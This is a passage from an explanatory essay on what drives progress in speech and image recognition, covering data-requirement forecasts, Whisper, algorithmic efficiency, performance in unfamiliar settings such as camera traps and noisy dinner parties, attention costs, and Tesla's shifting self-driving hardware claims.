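Nobody in the 1950s or 1960s had forecast how much training speech a recogniser would need. Moore (2003) did so in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* by extending a line on a graph of results from Lori Lamel and colleagues. They had trained a recogniser for broadcast news on between ten minutes and 140 hours of speech, and its error rate fell by a roughly constant number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in hours.

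In one series, 33 hours of speech with transcripts gave an error rate of 20.7%, and 123 hours gave 18.0%. That is a fall of about 4.7 points for each tenfold increase. To remove the remaining 18 points at that rate, the hours would have to increase tenfold another 18 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 3.8 times:

123 × 10^3.8 ≈ 780,000 hours.

Moore's own range for this series was 600,000 to 800,000 hours. An earlier series by the same researchers suggested 3 to 10 million hours.

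Moore roughly estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an eighty-year-old about 150,000. A ten-year-old understands speech well, but a machine trained on 10,000 hours would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong. Moore concluded that collecting more recordings would not be enough, and that researchers needed methods that learned more from each hour.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) described Whisper, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, with whatever transcripts came with it. That is in the middle of Moore's lower range and equals what four or five people hear in their lives. About 438,000 of the hours were English speech with English transcripts.

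Word errors did not approach zero. Whisper got under 3% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, without training on that collection, but about 13% on average across a wider range of English tests. Radford's group also trained a medium-sized version on smaller shares of the data:

| Hours | English words wrong |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
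| 681,070 | 9.9% |

At Moore's rate, the last step, a 12.5-fold increase in data, should have removed about 5 points, but it removed only one. Moore's straight line had to bend eventually, since an error rate cannot fall below zero, but here it bent well before reaching zero. Radford and his colleagues thought that larger models might benefit more from the full data, or that the gains from adding data were coming to an end.

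OpenAI trained the 2023 version of Whisper on even more speech. The total of 5 million hours lies within Moore's higher range, but an earlier version of Whisper, rather than people, had transcribed 4 million of them. OpenAI reported 10% to 20% fewer errors than before. In 2024, Nvidia trained a recogniser called Canary on only about 86,000 hours, and in its own tests Canary did better than Whisper in English and three other languages.

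Moore's figures were close to the amounts that companies later used, but this was partly luck, because those hours did not produce the result he had calculated. His conclusion about methods has held up better. The 2012 networks learned more than six times as much from each hour of telephone speech, and Canary needed about a sixtieth of the hours used to train the latest Whisper. On LibriSpeech's clearer recordings, the best systems now get less than 2% of words wrong.

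### Compute, data or methods

Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 digit network is a small test of what data, faster processors and neural network methods each contribute. The original pictures are lost, so he used similar ones from a later collection. Training took 90 seconds on his laptop instead of three days. The network got 82 of 2,007 test digits wrong, compared with 102 in the original, but the 3,000-fold increase in speed did not by itself improve accuracy. He then changed the methods and the data.

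| Version | Digits wrong, of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| 1989 design and amount of data | 82 |
| Modern training methods | 32 |
| Seven times as many pictures | 54 |
| Both | 24 |

The modern methods included shifting the training pictures by a pixel, so that the network saw more variety, and switching off random units during training, so that it could not simply memorise the pictures. These methods removed about 60% of the errors, while the extra pictures alone removed about a third. Both improvements needed more computing. The modern methods made training take almost four times as long. For the larger set of pictures, Karpathy ran 100 passes instead of 23, so the network saw 30 times as many pictures, counting repeats. On the Sun, that would have taken three months. Karpathy concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to keep improving the network. Programs now misread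 fewer than 0.3% of the digits in that later collection.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy had fallen. They retrained well-known networks until each matched AlexNet on ImageNet. By 2019, EfficientNet could do this with one forty-fourth of AlexNet's training compute, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as much calculation per pass. They estimated that hardware improving at its traditional rate would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period.

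The figure of 44 is approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30. On the other hand, the measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's large improvement over earlier programs. Hernandez and Brown thought that the methods that first make a task possible may save far more compute than later refinements.

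Erdil and Besiroglu used 124 published networks to divide the gains in ImageNet accuracy among computing, data and better methods. They fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training pictures and the year, with the year standing for better methods. Each cause's share depends on the order in which the calculation changes them, so they averaged over all six possible orders.

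| Improvement | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Better methods mattered most in the first years after AlexNet, when everybody trained on the same 1.2 million pictures, and compute and data mattered more later. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that new methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months. They attributed only a small share of the progress to data, but their comparison begins with a network already trained on ImageNet, so it cannot measure how much the first million labelled pictures contributed.

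More recent studies of language models cast doubt on the whole division. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from the move to the transformer, a type of network that gains more from extra computing than its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

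If that is right, progress cannot be divided between better methods and more compute, because the method helps little until the computer is large. Karpathy saw the same pattern with images, where a transformer small enough for LeCun to have trained did worse than the convolutional network. Gundlach's group also cites a 2021 study of speech in which transformers gained more from extra compute than LSTMs did. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the language experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23, a very long extrapolation.

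Epoch AI also suspects that better data produced much of the progress that researchers had credited to better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested this by training small language models with every combination of yearly model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The paper warns that larger models may benefit less from careful selection of text, and that the main benefit of new designs has been to make very large training runs possible.

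Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would count cleaner or better-chosen pictures as better methods, since it includes only the number of pictures. It also assumes that everyone had equally good methods in any given year, which Epoch AI's writer now regards as a serious weakness in his own similar work. The causes are also hard to separate because they rise together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts recent growth at about fivefold a year for training compute in the largest models and 2.5-fold for data. So the percentages in the table are best read as a sign that all three causes were large.

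### 1990 with the hardware of 2012

Graphics processors would not have been enough for naming objects in photographs without more labelled pictures. If LeCun's group had owned Krizhevsky's two graphics processors in 1990, but had only the labelled pictures of its own time, it could have trained its digit network in moments. The network would still have misread 4% or 5% of digits. A network as large as AlexNet would have had about 8,000 weights for each of the 7,291 pictures, and would have memorised them. AlexNet had 50 weights per picture when trained on ImageNet, and Krizhevsky and his colleagues still needed special measures against memorising.

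LeCun recalls in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* that interest in neural networks faded after the late 1980s partly because they needed so much data, which was expensive before the web. Still, a set of 1.2 million labeled photographs was probably within reach. If scanning a photograph takes a minute, and three people spend ten seconds each checking its label, the set takes 30,000 hours, or about 17 years of one person's working time. Finding 1,200 pictures each of a thousand kinds of thing would have taken longer. A project the size of ARPA's speech program could have attempted it, but nobody had good evidence that it would be worth the money.

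For telephone speech, by contrast, computing and methods held the field back more than data did. The best result of 2012 came from a neural network trained on 309 hours of the Switchboard conversations, which Texas Instruments had recorded in 1990 and 1991. With the processors of 2012 and the knowledge of how to train such a network, researchers could have had that result soon after the recordings were transcribed.

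If ImageNet had existed in 1990, training AlexNet on it would have taken 1,500 years on a workstation, but only seven on a Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time, which could do about 2 billion FLOP/s. The forty-fourfold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured would have cut the seven years to two months. However, EfficientNet's designers found its basic structure by having a program train and compare many candidate networks, and nobody could have run that search on a Cray at two months per network.

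## How recognition holds up when the context changes, 2018 to 2026

Researchers measured accuracy on ImageNet and Switchboard using test material collected in much the same way as the training material, so a recogniser can do well partly because the surroundings are familiar. To measure this effect, researchers keep the objects or words the same and change the background, the room or the noise.

### Animals at new camera locations

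Biologists leave cameras in the wild that take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place and photographs the same bushes and rocks thousands of times. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 such pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a convolutional network on pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures that the same cameras took on other days and on pictures from nine other cameras. The species were the same and occurred in similar proportions.

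| What the network had to go on | Wrong at known locations | Wrong at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole pictures from one burst of up to five | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Animal cut out of the picture | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cut-outs from one burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

Cropping the images to the animal removed most of the background and more than halved the errors. The network still made 2.4 times as many errors at new locations as at known ones, so the scenery outside the crop cannot fully explain the gap. A crop keeps some background, as well as the lighting and the camera angle.

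More pictures from the same ten cameras hardly helped at new locations. The network correctly identified 80.6% of the cut-outs there when trained on a quarter of the pictures, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. Beery and colleagues also estimated how many examples of a species the network needed for a given error rate. It needed 10,000 examples to reach the same error rate at new locations that it reached with 500 at known ones, so a wildlife survey planned from the results at known locations would have underestimated the labelling by a factor of 20.

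The ability to find animals carried over to new locations much better than the ability to identify their species. A program that drew boxes around animals scored about 77% at known locations and 71% at new ones. When it could use the whole burst of photos, it scored about 85% at both. Later systems therefore used one program to find the animal and another to identify its species from the cropped image.

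*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes a system of this kind for 28 classes of British wildlife. Fergus tested two versions on about 20,000 volunteers' photographs from outside the training data, and they got 88.8% and 90.6% right. With a tenth of the training pictures, about 150 per class, accuracy was similar, and training took 22 minutes on one graphics processor. The animals and cameras differ from those of 2018, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but 150 is far fewer than 10,000. Fergus could manage with so few because he started from a network that other organisations had already trained on an enormous collection of pictures, and that earlier training had used most of the computing.

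Recognition systems still lose accuracy at new locations. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), which tests recognition of crop-damaging animals in Japan, calls this loss a central challenge. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) reports that accuracy also falls substantially at a fixed site over long periods as seasons and habitats change.

### Household objects in the wrong room

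For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid almost 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes. Each person followed instructions on a phone for which object to fetch, which of four rooms to take it to, how to turn it and what angle to photograph it from. The program chose the room, rotation and angle at random, so a teapot could end up on its side in a bedroom. The researchers kept 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object.

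In some ways these pictures are easier than ImageNet's, because the object is usually in the middle and almost never hidden. Six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to one of the best of 2018, still showed a 40–45% drop in performance on the kinds of object found in both collections.

The drop does not measure the effect of the room alone, since the rotation and the angle changed too. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) also argues that Barbu's group should have given the networks only the object to be identified, instead of whole scenes that often contained several objects. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), removing the surroundings helped, as it had with the animals, and the networks recovered much of the lost accuracy.

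Models have since become much better at recognizing the objects in ObjectNet. By 2022, the best models trained on images and text together named more than 80% of them correctly at the first guess, without training on the collection. *Perception Encoder* (2025) uses ObjectNet as one of many routine tests.

Such a model consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. During training, the program adjusts both networks so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists, while a picture and somebody else's caption get different ones. To name an object, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a teapot" and picks the closest. The usual measure multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, after scaling each list to length 1. If the picture gives (0.6, 0.8), "teapot" gives (0.8, 0.6) and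 "hammer" gives (1, 0), the scores are

teapot: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

hammer: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60.

Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more. The captions come from the web, so nobody has to choose a thousand categories in advance. The pictures also show far more settings than ImageNet's do.

### When the scene suggests the wrong answer

Training on so many scenes also teaches a model which things usually go together. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested the effect with 50 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Both questions in a pair concern the same photograph and have the same correct answer. One photograph shows a baseball field with both a bat and a vehicle in it. The ordinary question is whether it contains a bat, and the harder one is whether it contains a vehicle. Another shows a cow in a field, with no truck or sheep. The ordinary question is about a truck, and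 the harder one is about a sheep, which would fit the scene.

Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, correctly answered between 96% and 100% of the ordinary questions and between 56% and about 60% of the harder ones, where guessing would have given 50%. In other pictures, GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

A short calculation shows why a scene can overrule the object. Suppose the pixels favour "train" over "no train" by 5 to 1, but only one office photograph in a thousand contains a train. By Bayes's rule, the combined odds are

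5 × (1 ÷ 999) ≈ 1 to 200

against a train. For most office pictures, "no" is the sensible answer. It is wrong for the one with a train in it, and a machine can avoid the mistake only by getting stronger evidence from the pixels.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of context. Within a pair, the photograph stays the same but the object changes, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be harder to see than a bat. Li and colleagues also made a larger test of 2,000 questions, on which GPT-5 scored 78.6 out of 100 and a much smaller Chinese model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6. They chose the unexpected objects from the smaller things in each picture, so size may also account for some of the errors on this test.

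GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. In *AdaLoop* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of a set of visual puzzles about matching, counting and folding shapes, and 80.6% of a second set designed to differ from the first. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 71.3% to 48.7%. The puzzles don't test the effect of misleading backgrounds, and the second set may just be harder. Still, a forecaster who had only the first set of results would have overestimated all three models' scores on the second.

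### Dinner parties and noisy meetings

The CHiME-6 speech recognition test changes almost everything at once. It uses recordings of dinner parties, each lasting two hours or more, that groups of four people held in their homes. Six devices with four microphones each, placed around the kitchen, dining room and living room, recorded people as they cooked, ate, walked about and talked over one another. *Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend* (2019) attributes the difficulty of such recordings to overlapping voices, noise and echoes, very casual conversation, and possibly too little training data.

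The transcript has to show who said what, so a word given to the wrong speaker counts as an error. By this measure, a basic system from the 2020 contest had an error rate of about 78%. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025), a review of the contests that followed, reports that the best systems were still above 30%. *Cross-Talk Speech Reduction, by Separation, for Separation* (2026) lowered the rate to 28.5%, which is a large improvement in six years but still more than one word in four.

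Most customers do not have 24 microphones. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) gave commercial recognisers a single microphone's recording of each event. They also tested 129 office meetings, first as recorded and then with the voices muffled and with room noise and sounds such as typing and doors added. The speech was on average about ten times as powerful as the added noise. Both versions of a meeting have the same words and voices, so comparing them isolates the effect of the surroundings. The table counts only wrong words, regardless of who spoke them.

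| Recogniser | Office meetings | Same meetings with noise | Dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 30.4% | 35.8% | 35.0% |
| AssemblyAI | 31.9% | 39.7% | 39.9% |
| OpenAI | 39.3% | 47.0% | 53.1% |
| Deepgram | 31.7% | 50.3% | 82.6% |

ElevenLabs and Deepgram performed almost the same in the original meetings but very differently in the noisy ones, so a customer who had tested them only in a quiet office would have learned little about how well they work at a dinner party. Vispute and colleagues work for a company with a competing product, but the recogniser in that product did worse than ElevenLabs on this measure. The figures are somewhat too high for all the systems, because when two people talk at once, their words can be correctly written down in more than one order.

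Overlap is a large part of the problem, since people talk over each other in about 30% of the speech in these meetings. Vispute and colleagues tried several ways of dealing with it in 20 of the meetings. When their program separated the voices before transcribing them, 34.4% of words were wrong or credited to the wrong person. When it transcribed the mixture, the figure was 42.5%, and when it skipped the overlapping parts, 55.4%. None of these versions had any extra knowledge of English or of the meeting, so better processing of the sound made a big difference on its own, as in Lippmann's comparisons.

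Many of these errors matter less than they used to, because a language model can make sense of a bad transcript. Cornell and colleagues found that, for office meetings, some transcripts with more than 50% errors produced summaries roughly as good as those from the best transcripts, which had about 11%. Harpy similarly made fewer semantic errors than sentence errors. Errors still matter when every word or digit must be right, as in a quotation or a telephone number.

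### The auditory Turing test

For *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), Noever and McKee collected 131 sound clips that they expected people to understand and machines to get wrong. The clips included overlapping voices, heavy noise, stretched words, echoes, speech played backwards, and lisps or exaggerated accents made by replacing one speech sound with another. Nine volunteers averaged 52%. The best machine, a version of GPT-4o that accepts sound, got nine clips right, or 6.9%. Whisper's "base" version and the version that OpenAI hosts online each got six.

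These results are a poor guide to how well machines can recognise speech. Some of the clips came from audio CAPTCHAs, which websites use to keep programs out, so they were designed to defeat speech recognisers. Three of the four Whisper versions with listed scores were small. The volunteers' scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the tasks as effortless for people.

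*RAIL* (2026), a broader hearing test, gives less dramatic results. GPT-4o's audio version scored 53.4 out of 100 on the tasks that people also took. People did better than every model overall. On the models' weakest task, the best model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 38.9 and people scored 54.2, but models did better than people on several other specific skills. A model's score can evidently range from 7 to 53 depending on which sounds are in the test.

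Noever and McKee also gave a recogniser context by telling it what kind of difficulty to expect, such as two speakers or stretched words, but this had almost no effect. Results on overlapping speech improved significantly when a program separated the voices first.

### How a recogniser takes in context

The oldest way to supply context is a list of words the speaker is likely to use, such as the names in a telephone's address book. Imagine that somebody says "call Niamh", an Irish name pronounced "Neev". The sound fits "Niamh" slightly better than "Eve", but "Eve" is far more common in text. With invented figures, the formula that IBM used gives

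- Niamh: 0.0006 × 0.00002 = 0.000000012
- Eve: 0.0004 × 0.001 = 0.0000004.

"Eve" outscores "Niamh" by 33 to 1. If Niamh is in the address book, the program can multiply that name's score by 100, and "Niamh" then wins by 3 to 1. A large bonus helps the program recognize rare names but also makes it insert them where nobody said them, and this risk grows with the length of the list.

Newer speech recognisers can take context as ordinary text. Whisper, for example, accepts the transcript of the audio just before the segment it is transcribing. A recogniser built around a language model can also accept a list of names, a description of the meeting or an earlier conversation, and it learns during training how much to rely on them.

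Earlier dialogue has helped recognisers less than Pierce's argument about the noisy train might suggest. One team in the CHiME contests reported significant improvements on dinner-party speech from a language model that took earlier utterances into account. Another team used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, to choose between possible transcripts based on earlier utterances, and gained almost nothing. Cornell and colleagues suspect that this team's recogniser, which contained three smaller language models, already predicted words too well for Llama 2 to add much.

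Information about the speakers helped much more. *Cross-Talk Speech Reduction, by Separation, for Separation* compares dinner-party results when a program had to work out who was speaking at each moment with results when the researchers supplied the true times.

| Dinner-party system | Program estimates who spoke when | Researchers supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Best contest entry with estimated times | 33.5% | 23.9% |
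| Older separation method, 2026 recogniser | 33.5% | 29.7% |
| New separation method, 2026 recogniser | 28.5% | 19.5% |
| Microphones worn by the speakers | 27.2% | 19.5% |

With the new method, supplying the times removed almost a third of the errors. The true reduction is a little smaller, because the first column also counts words that appear at the wrong time as errors. In the last row, the recogniser got nearly a fifth of the words wrong even with a microphone on each speaker and the correct times. Some of these errors came from other people's voices reaching the microphone, and when a program reduced those voices, the rate fell to 15.0%. The remaining errors cannot be due to distance from the microphone.

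Video is another possible source of information. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (2025) introduced a contest in which programs get video and sound from a room with several conversations, and must transcribe the speech and group the speakers by conversation. The best of the organisers' own systems had a combined error rate of 35%.

### What long context costs

Most of these systems are transformers, which use context through a calculation called attention. The input is a row of positions, each representing a piece of a word, a patch of a picture or a short slice of sound. The program describes each position with a list of numbers, then uses that list to compute three more, called the query, the key and the value. It then updates the description of the word "pen" in three steps.

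1. The program multiplies the query for "pen" with the key of every position, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives each position a score. (It also divides the scores by a constant to keep them from growing too large.)
2. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the scores for "toy", "box" and "was" are 2, 1 and 0, it raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to each of these powers and gets 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing by their total, 11.11, gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%.
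3. It mixes the values in these proportions and adds the result to the description of "pen".

The word "pen" therefore gets a different description next to "toy box" than next to "inkstand". Training sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody has to specify which words should influence which.

The computing load comes from comparing every position with every other. An input of 1,000 positions needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million comparisons, and doubling it to 2,000 positions quadruples that to 4 million. Models that write text compare each position only with earlier ones, which roughly halves both numbers but leaves the ratio the same.

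A transformer also does a lot of work on each position separately, and that work only doubles. For *n* positions with *d* numbers each, a standard layer takes about

24*nd*² + 4*n*²*d* FLOP,

where the second term is the attention. The two terms are equal when *n* is six times *d*. If *d* is 1,000, doubling the input from 1,500 to 3,000 positions multiplies the total by 2.4, and only far above 6,000 positions does it come close to 4.

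Whisper divides sound into 50 positions a second and processes 30 seconds, or 1,500 positions, at a time. At that rate, a recording of a two-and-a-half-hour dinner party has 450,000 positions.

- In 300 separate pieces, it needs 300 × 1,500² = 675 million comparisons per layer.
- As a single input, it needs 450,000² ≈ 203 billion, which is 300 times as many.

When *d* is 1,000, the whole layer needs 61 times as much computing to process the single input as to process the pieces. With the single input, though, the recogniser could use a remark from early in the meal to interpret one made near the end.

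Keeping the earlier conversation as text takes much less computing. The two parties in the CHiME-6 test contain about 28,000 words each. At one position per word, each party requires 28,000² ≈ 800 million comparisons, about a 250th as many as for the sound. But the text no longer contains the voices, and any mistakes in the transcript become part of the context.

Engineers have several ways to reduce the time or computation that long inputs require. In windowed attention, each position compares itself only with its neighbours. With a window of 1,500 positions, the dinner party again needs 675 million comparisons, and information can still travel further by passing through several layers. Sparse attention also compares each position with a limited number of distant ones. Linear attention and state-space models replace the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so computation grows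 only in proportion to the length, but the summary may lose a detail that matters later. Retrieval searches a store of documents or past conversations and puts only the relevant passages into the input. FlashAttention still makes all the comparisons, but it runs faster because it moves less data in and out of the chip's main memory.

Using even a short stretch of context adds computing. The separation program in *Cross-Talk Speech Reduction, by Separation, for Separation* processes 12 seconds of sound at a time and keeps the result for only the middle four, so that it has four seconds of context on either side. It therefore processes every second of the party three times. The contest systems also needed a lot of computing. One that its builders had designed for efficiency took 2.46 seconds to process each second of sound, though they had not yet optimised the code. Newell's group had allowed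 "a few times real time" in 1971.

### "The box was in the pen" today

Current language models translate Bar-Hillel's story correctly, interpreting the "pen" that holds John's toy box as a playpen. They learned enough about boxes, children and pens from huge amounts of text to choose that meaning, so nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia that he thought a program would need. Attention by itself compares words without regard to their order, but a transformer also receives information about each word's position, so it can distinguish "The pen was in the inkstand" from "The inkstand was in the pen".

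Bar-Hillel's "pen" sentence has become a weak test, however. Researchers have reprinted it for more than sixty years, usually with the answer next to it, so the training data of a model trained on the web may contain the answer many times. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007), for example, gives the story, both meanings of "pen" and the right choice. New sentences with ambiguous words are a better test, and these were still a research problem when *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) looked for ways to make language models choose the right meaning more often. Success on one famous example also doesn't show how often a system fails on ordinary text, and Bar-Hillel's practical argument for keeping an editor depended on that failure rate.

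Translation also depends on how much text the system receives at once. A system that translates one sentence at a time receives "The box was in the pen" without the earlier mention of John and his toys. It has to guess that the box is an ordinary one, but a jeweller's box or a farmer's pen would need a different translation.

### Context that training cannot supply

A model can learn the usual size of a toy box in advance because it is the same for everybody, but somebody has to provide the fact that John lost a particular box, which is specific to one story. The same distinction applies to speech and vision. Training can teach a recogniser that Niamh is a name and how people pronounce it, but not that the speaker has a friend called Niamh. Similarly, a camera system can learn what a species looks like at night, but somebody has to supply the camera's location. SpeciesNet, a worldwide system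 that Fergus used for comparison, takes the location as a separate input and uses it to rule out animals that do not live there.

A different sensor is sometimes the easiest source of information. In Britain, conservationists want to feed contraceptives to invasive grey squirrels but not to protected red ones. Fergus describes a feeder with a scale that opens its door only to animals above a certain weight. Its designers expect a 450-gram limit to keep out every red squirrel and admit more than 90% of the grey ones. The scale needs almost no computing and does not depend on the light or the background.

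The times at which people speak at a dinner party belong with the things a machine can learn to find, since they are in the recording, however hard they are to extract. A better program could in principle save all the errors that the true times saved. For other errors there is nothing to extract. "Sean" and "Shawn" sound the same, and if a speaker gives no other clue, no amount of listening will settle the spelling. If one word in a hundred is a name with two equally likely spellings, a recogniser with perfect hearing will still get

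1% × ½ = 0.5%

of the words wrong. When Moore extended his line to an error rate of zero, he was counting on more hours of speech to remove errors of this kind as well. A list of the people at the meeting would remove them at once, for the price of a few dozen extra positions in the input.

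## Forecasts of the onboard computing that driverless cars need, 2016 to 2026

On 19 October 2016, the car maker Tesla announced that every car it built would now have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety well above a human driver's, though the software was still to come. Papert and Licklider had forecast when a task would be done, but Tesla specified the equipment needed and sold it. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reprints the announcement, which lists eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar and a computer more than 40 times as powerful as the previous one.

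Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters that the hardware was capable of "Level 5 autonomy", The Drive reported. Level 5 means driving without human help anywhere a person could drive. Ferris (2016), in *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware*, adds that Musk planned a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the drive did not happen by then.

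### One computer after another

Tesla was already designing a replacement. It had formed its chip team in February 2016, eight months before the announcement, according to WikiChip. Electrek's *Tesla has a new Autopilot ‘2.5’ hardware suite with more computing power* (2017) reports that Musk had also said Tesla could upgrade the computer if it fell short.

In April 2019 Tesla conceded that the 2016 computer was not enough and presented its own design, Hardware 3, as the only upgrade that full autonomy would need, The Drive reported. "All you need to do is improve the software," Musk said, in remarks that Slashdot reposted. He expected the software to be reliable enough by the middle of 2020 that nobody would have to pay attention, according to Slashdot's *Tesla Plans To Launch a Robotaxi Network In 2020* (2019).

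Makers of chips for driverless cars give their chips' speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. These operations are mostly multiplications and additions of small whole numbers, and they are simpler than floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Computer | In cars from | Speed and other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2 | October 2016 | Over 40 times its predecessor |
| Hardware 2.5 | August 2017 | Somewhat more than Hardware 2 |
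| Hardware 3 | March 2019 | 144 TOPS; 21 times the pictures per second of Hardware 2.5 |
| Hardware 4, or AI4 | Early 2023 | 3 to 8 times Hardware 3; sharper cameras |
| AI4.5 | January 2026 | No announced speed; apparently three chips instead of two |
| AI4 Plus | Planned for 2027 | About 10% faster than AI4, with twice the memory |
| AI5 | Volume production planned for spring 2027 | About ten times AI4; for robots and data centres first |

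Autoevolution gives the wide range for Hardware 4 and reports that in 2024 it was still running Hardware 3's software in emulation. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) describes the two later versions of AI4, and 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) gives the date and speed of AI5.

Musk gave up on Hardware 3 in stages. In January 2025 an investor asked whether the older cars would need new computers. Tesla's finance chief answered that the company had not given up on them. Musk then said that Tesla would have to replace the computer for everyone who had bought the self-driving package, and that he was "kind of glad that not that many people" had (transcript in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*, Steiner, 2025). In October 2025 the finance chief again told investors that Tesla had "not completely given up" (Electrek, 2025). In April 2026 Musk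 said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" to drive unsupervised, which affects about 4 million cars. Quartz (2026) reports that these cars would need new cameras as well as new computers, and that Musk talked of building "microfactories" in large cities to fit them.

By October 2026 Tesla had no schedule for this. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that the company skipped the question while answering less popular ones. On the same call its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said he expected customers' cars to drive unsupervised "somewhere around Q2 next year". At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk gave a new explanation for Hardware 3's shortcomings, a fault in the chip. He also raised the possibility of a new-car discount for owners who had bought the package, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026).

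### What the 2016 estimate left out

The 2016 announcement is about seeing, and promises a "view of the world that a driver alone cannot access", in every direction at once. Driving also requires memory, prediction and the ability to cope with rare events.

A driverless car needs memory to keep track of a child who has walked behind a parked van. Its cameras show only the van, so a program that processes each picture separately would not account for the child. In January 2025 Elluswamy said that the software's memory was still limited and that his team would increase it, and he spoke of minutes of context. He also planned to use larger networks and to use microphones to detect emergency vehicles.

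The number of possible outcomes multiplies with each road user and each moment that a driverless car has to predict. If each of six nearby road users may carry on, slow down or turn, there are 3^6 = 729 combinations for the next moment and 729² = 531,441 for the next two moments. A program can discard most of them, as Harpy did with sentences, but only if it has information about what people in that position usually do.

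Rare driving situations often require knowledge that the camera images don't contain. Musk gave the example of bus lanes in Chinese cities, which other cars may use only at certain hours. The car has to read the sign and know what time it is, and a mistake brings an automatic fine. Tesla could not take its video out of China or train its networks there, so it simulated the lanes and used street videos from the internet.

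The type of neural network also changed. When Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues presented their Hardware 3 design at a chip conference in 2019, they used a convolutional network as their example. By 2025 Musk was praising transformers, a network design first published eight months after his 2016 claim.

### How the required speed grows

Hardware 3's published figures are enough for a rough calculation. Each chip has two accelerators, and each of these has a grid of 96 by 96 multipliers that run about 2 billion times a second. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, that makes

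96 × 96 × 2 × 2 billion ≈ 37 TOPS,

or about 72 TOPS per chip in practice. The computer has two chips, hence the advertised 144. But The Driven reports that both process the same data and compare their results, so that the car can survive a failure. The useful speed is therefore 72 TOPS. Reliability has already taken half of the computing.

The chip could process 2,100 pictures or about 2.5 billion pixels a second, according to InvestorPlace's *Tesla Autonomy Investor Day 2019* (2019). At full speed that is

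72 trillion ÷ 2.5 billion ≈ 29,000 operations per pixel,

somewhat fewer than AlexNet's 44,000. The speed a car needs for this kind of network is

cameras × pictures per second × pixels × operations per pixel.

If each of the eight cameras takes 36 pictures a second, at 1.2 million pixels per picture, processing them requires 10 TOPS, a seventh of what one Hardware 3 chip offered. In 2019, Hardware 3 therefore seemed to have far more computing power than it needed.

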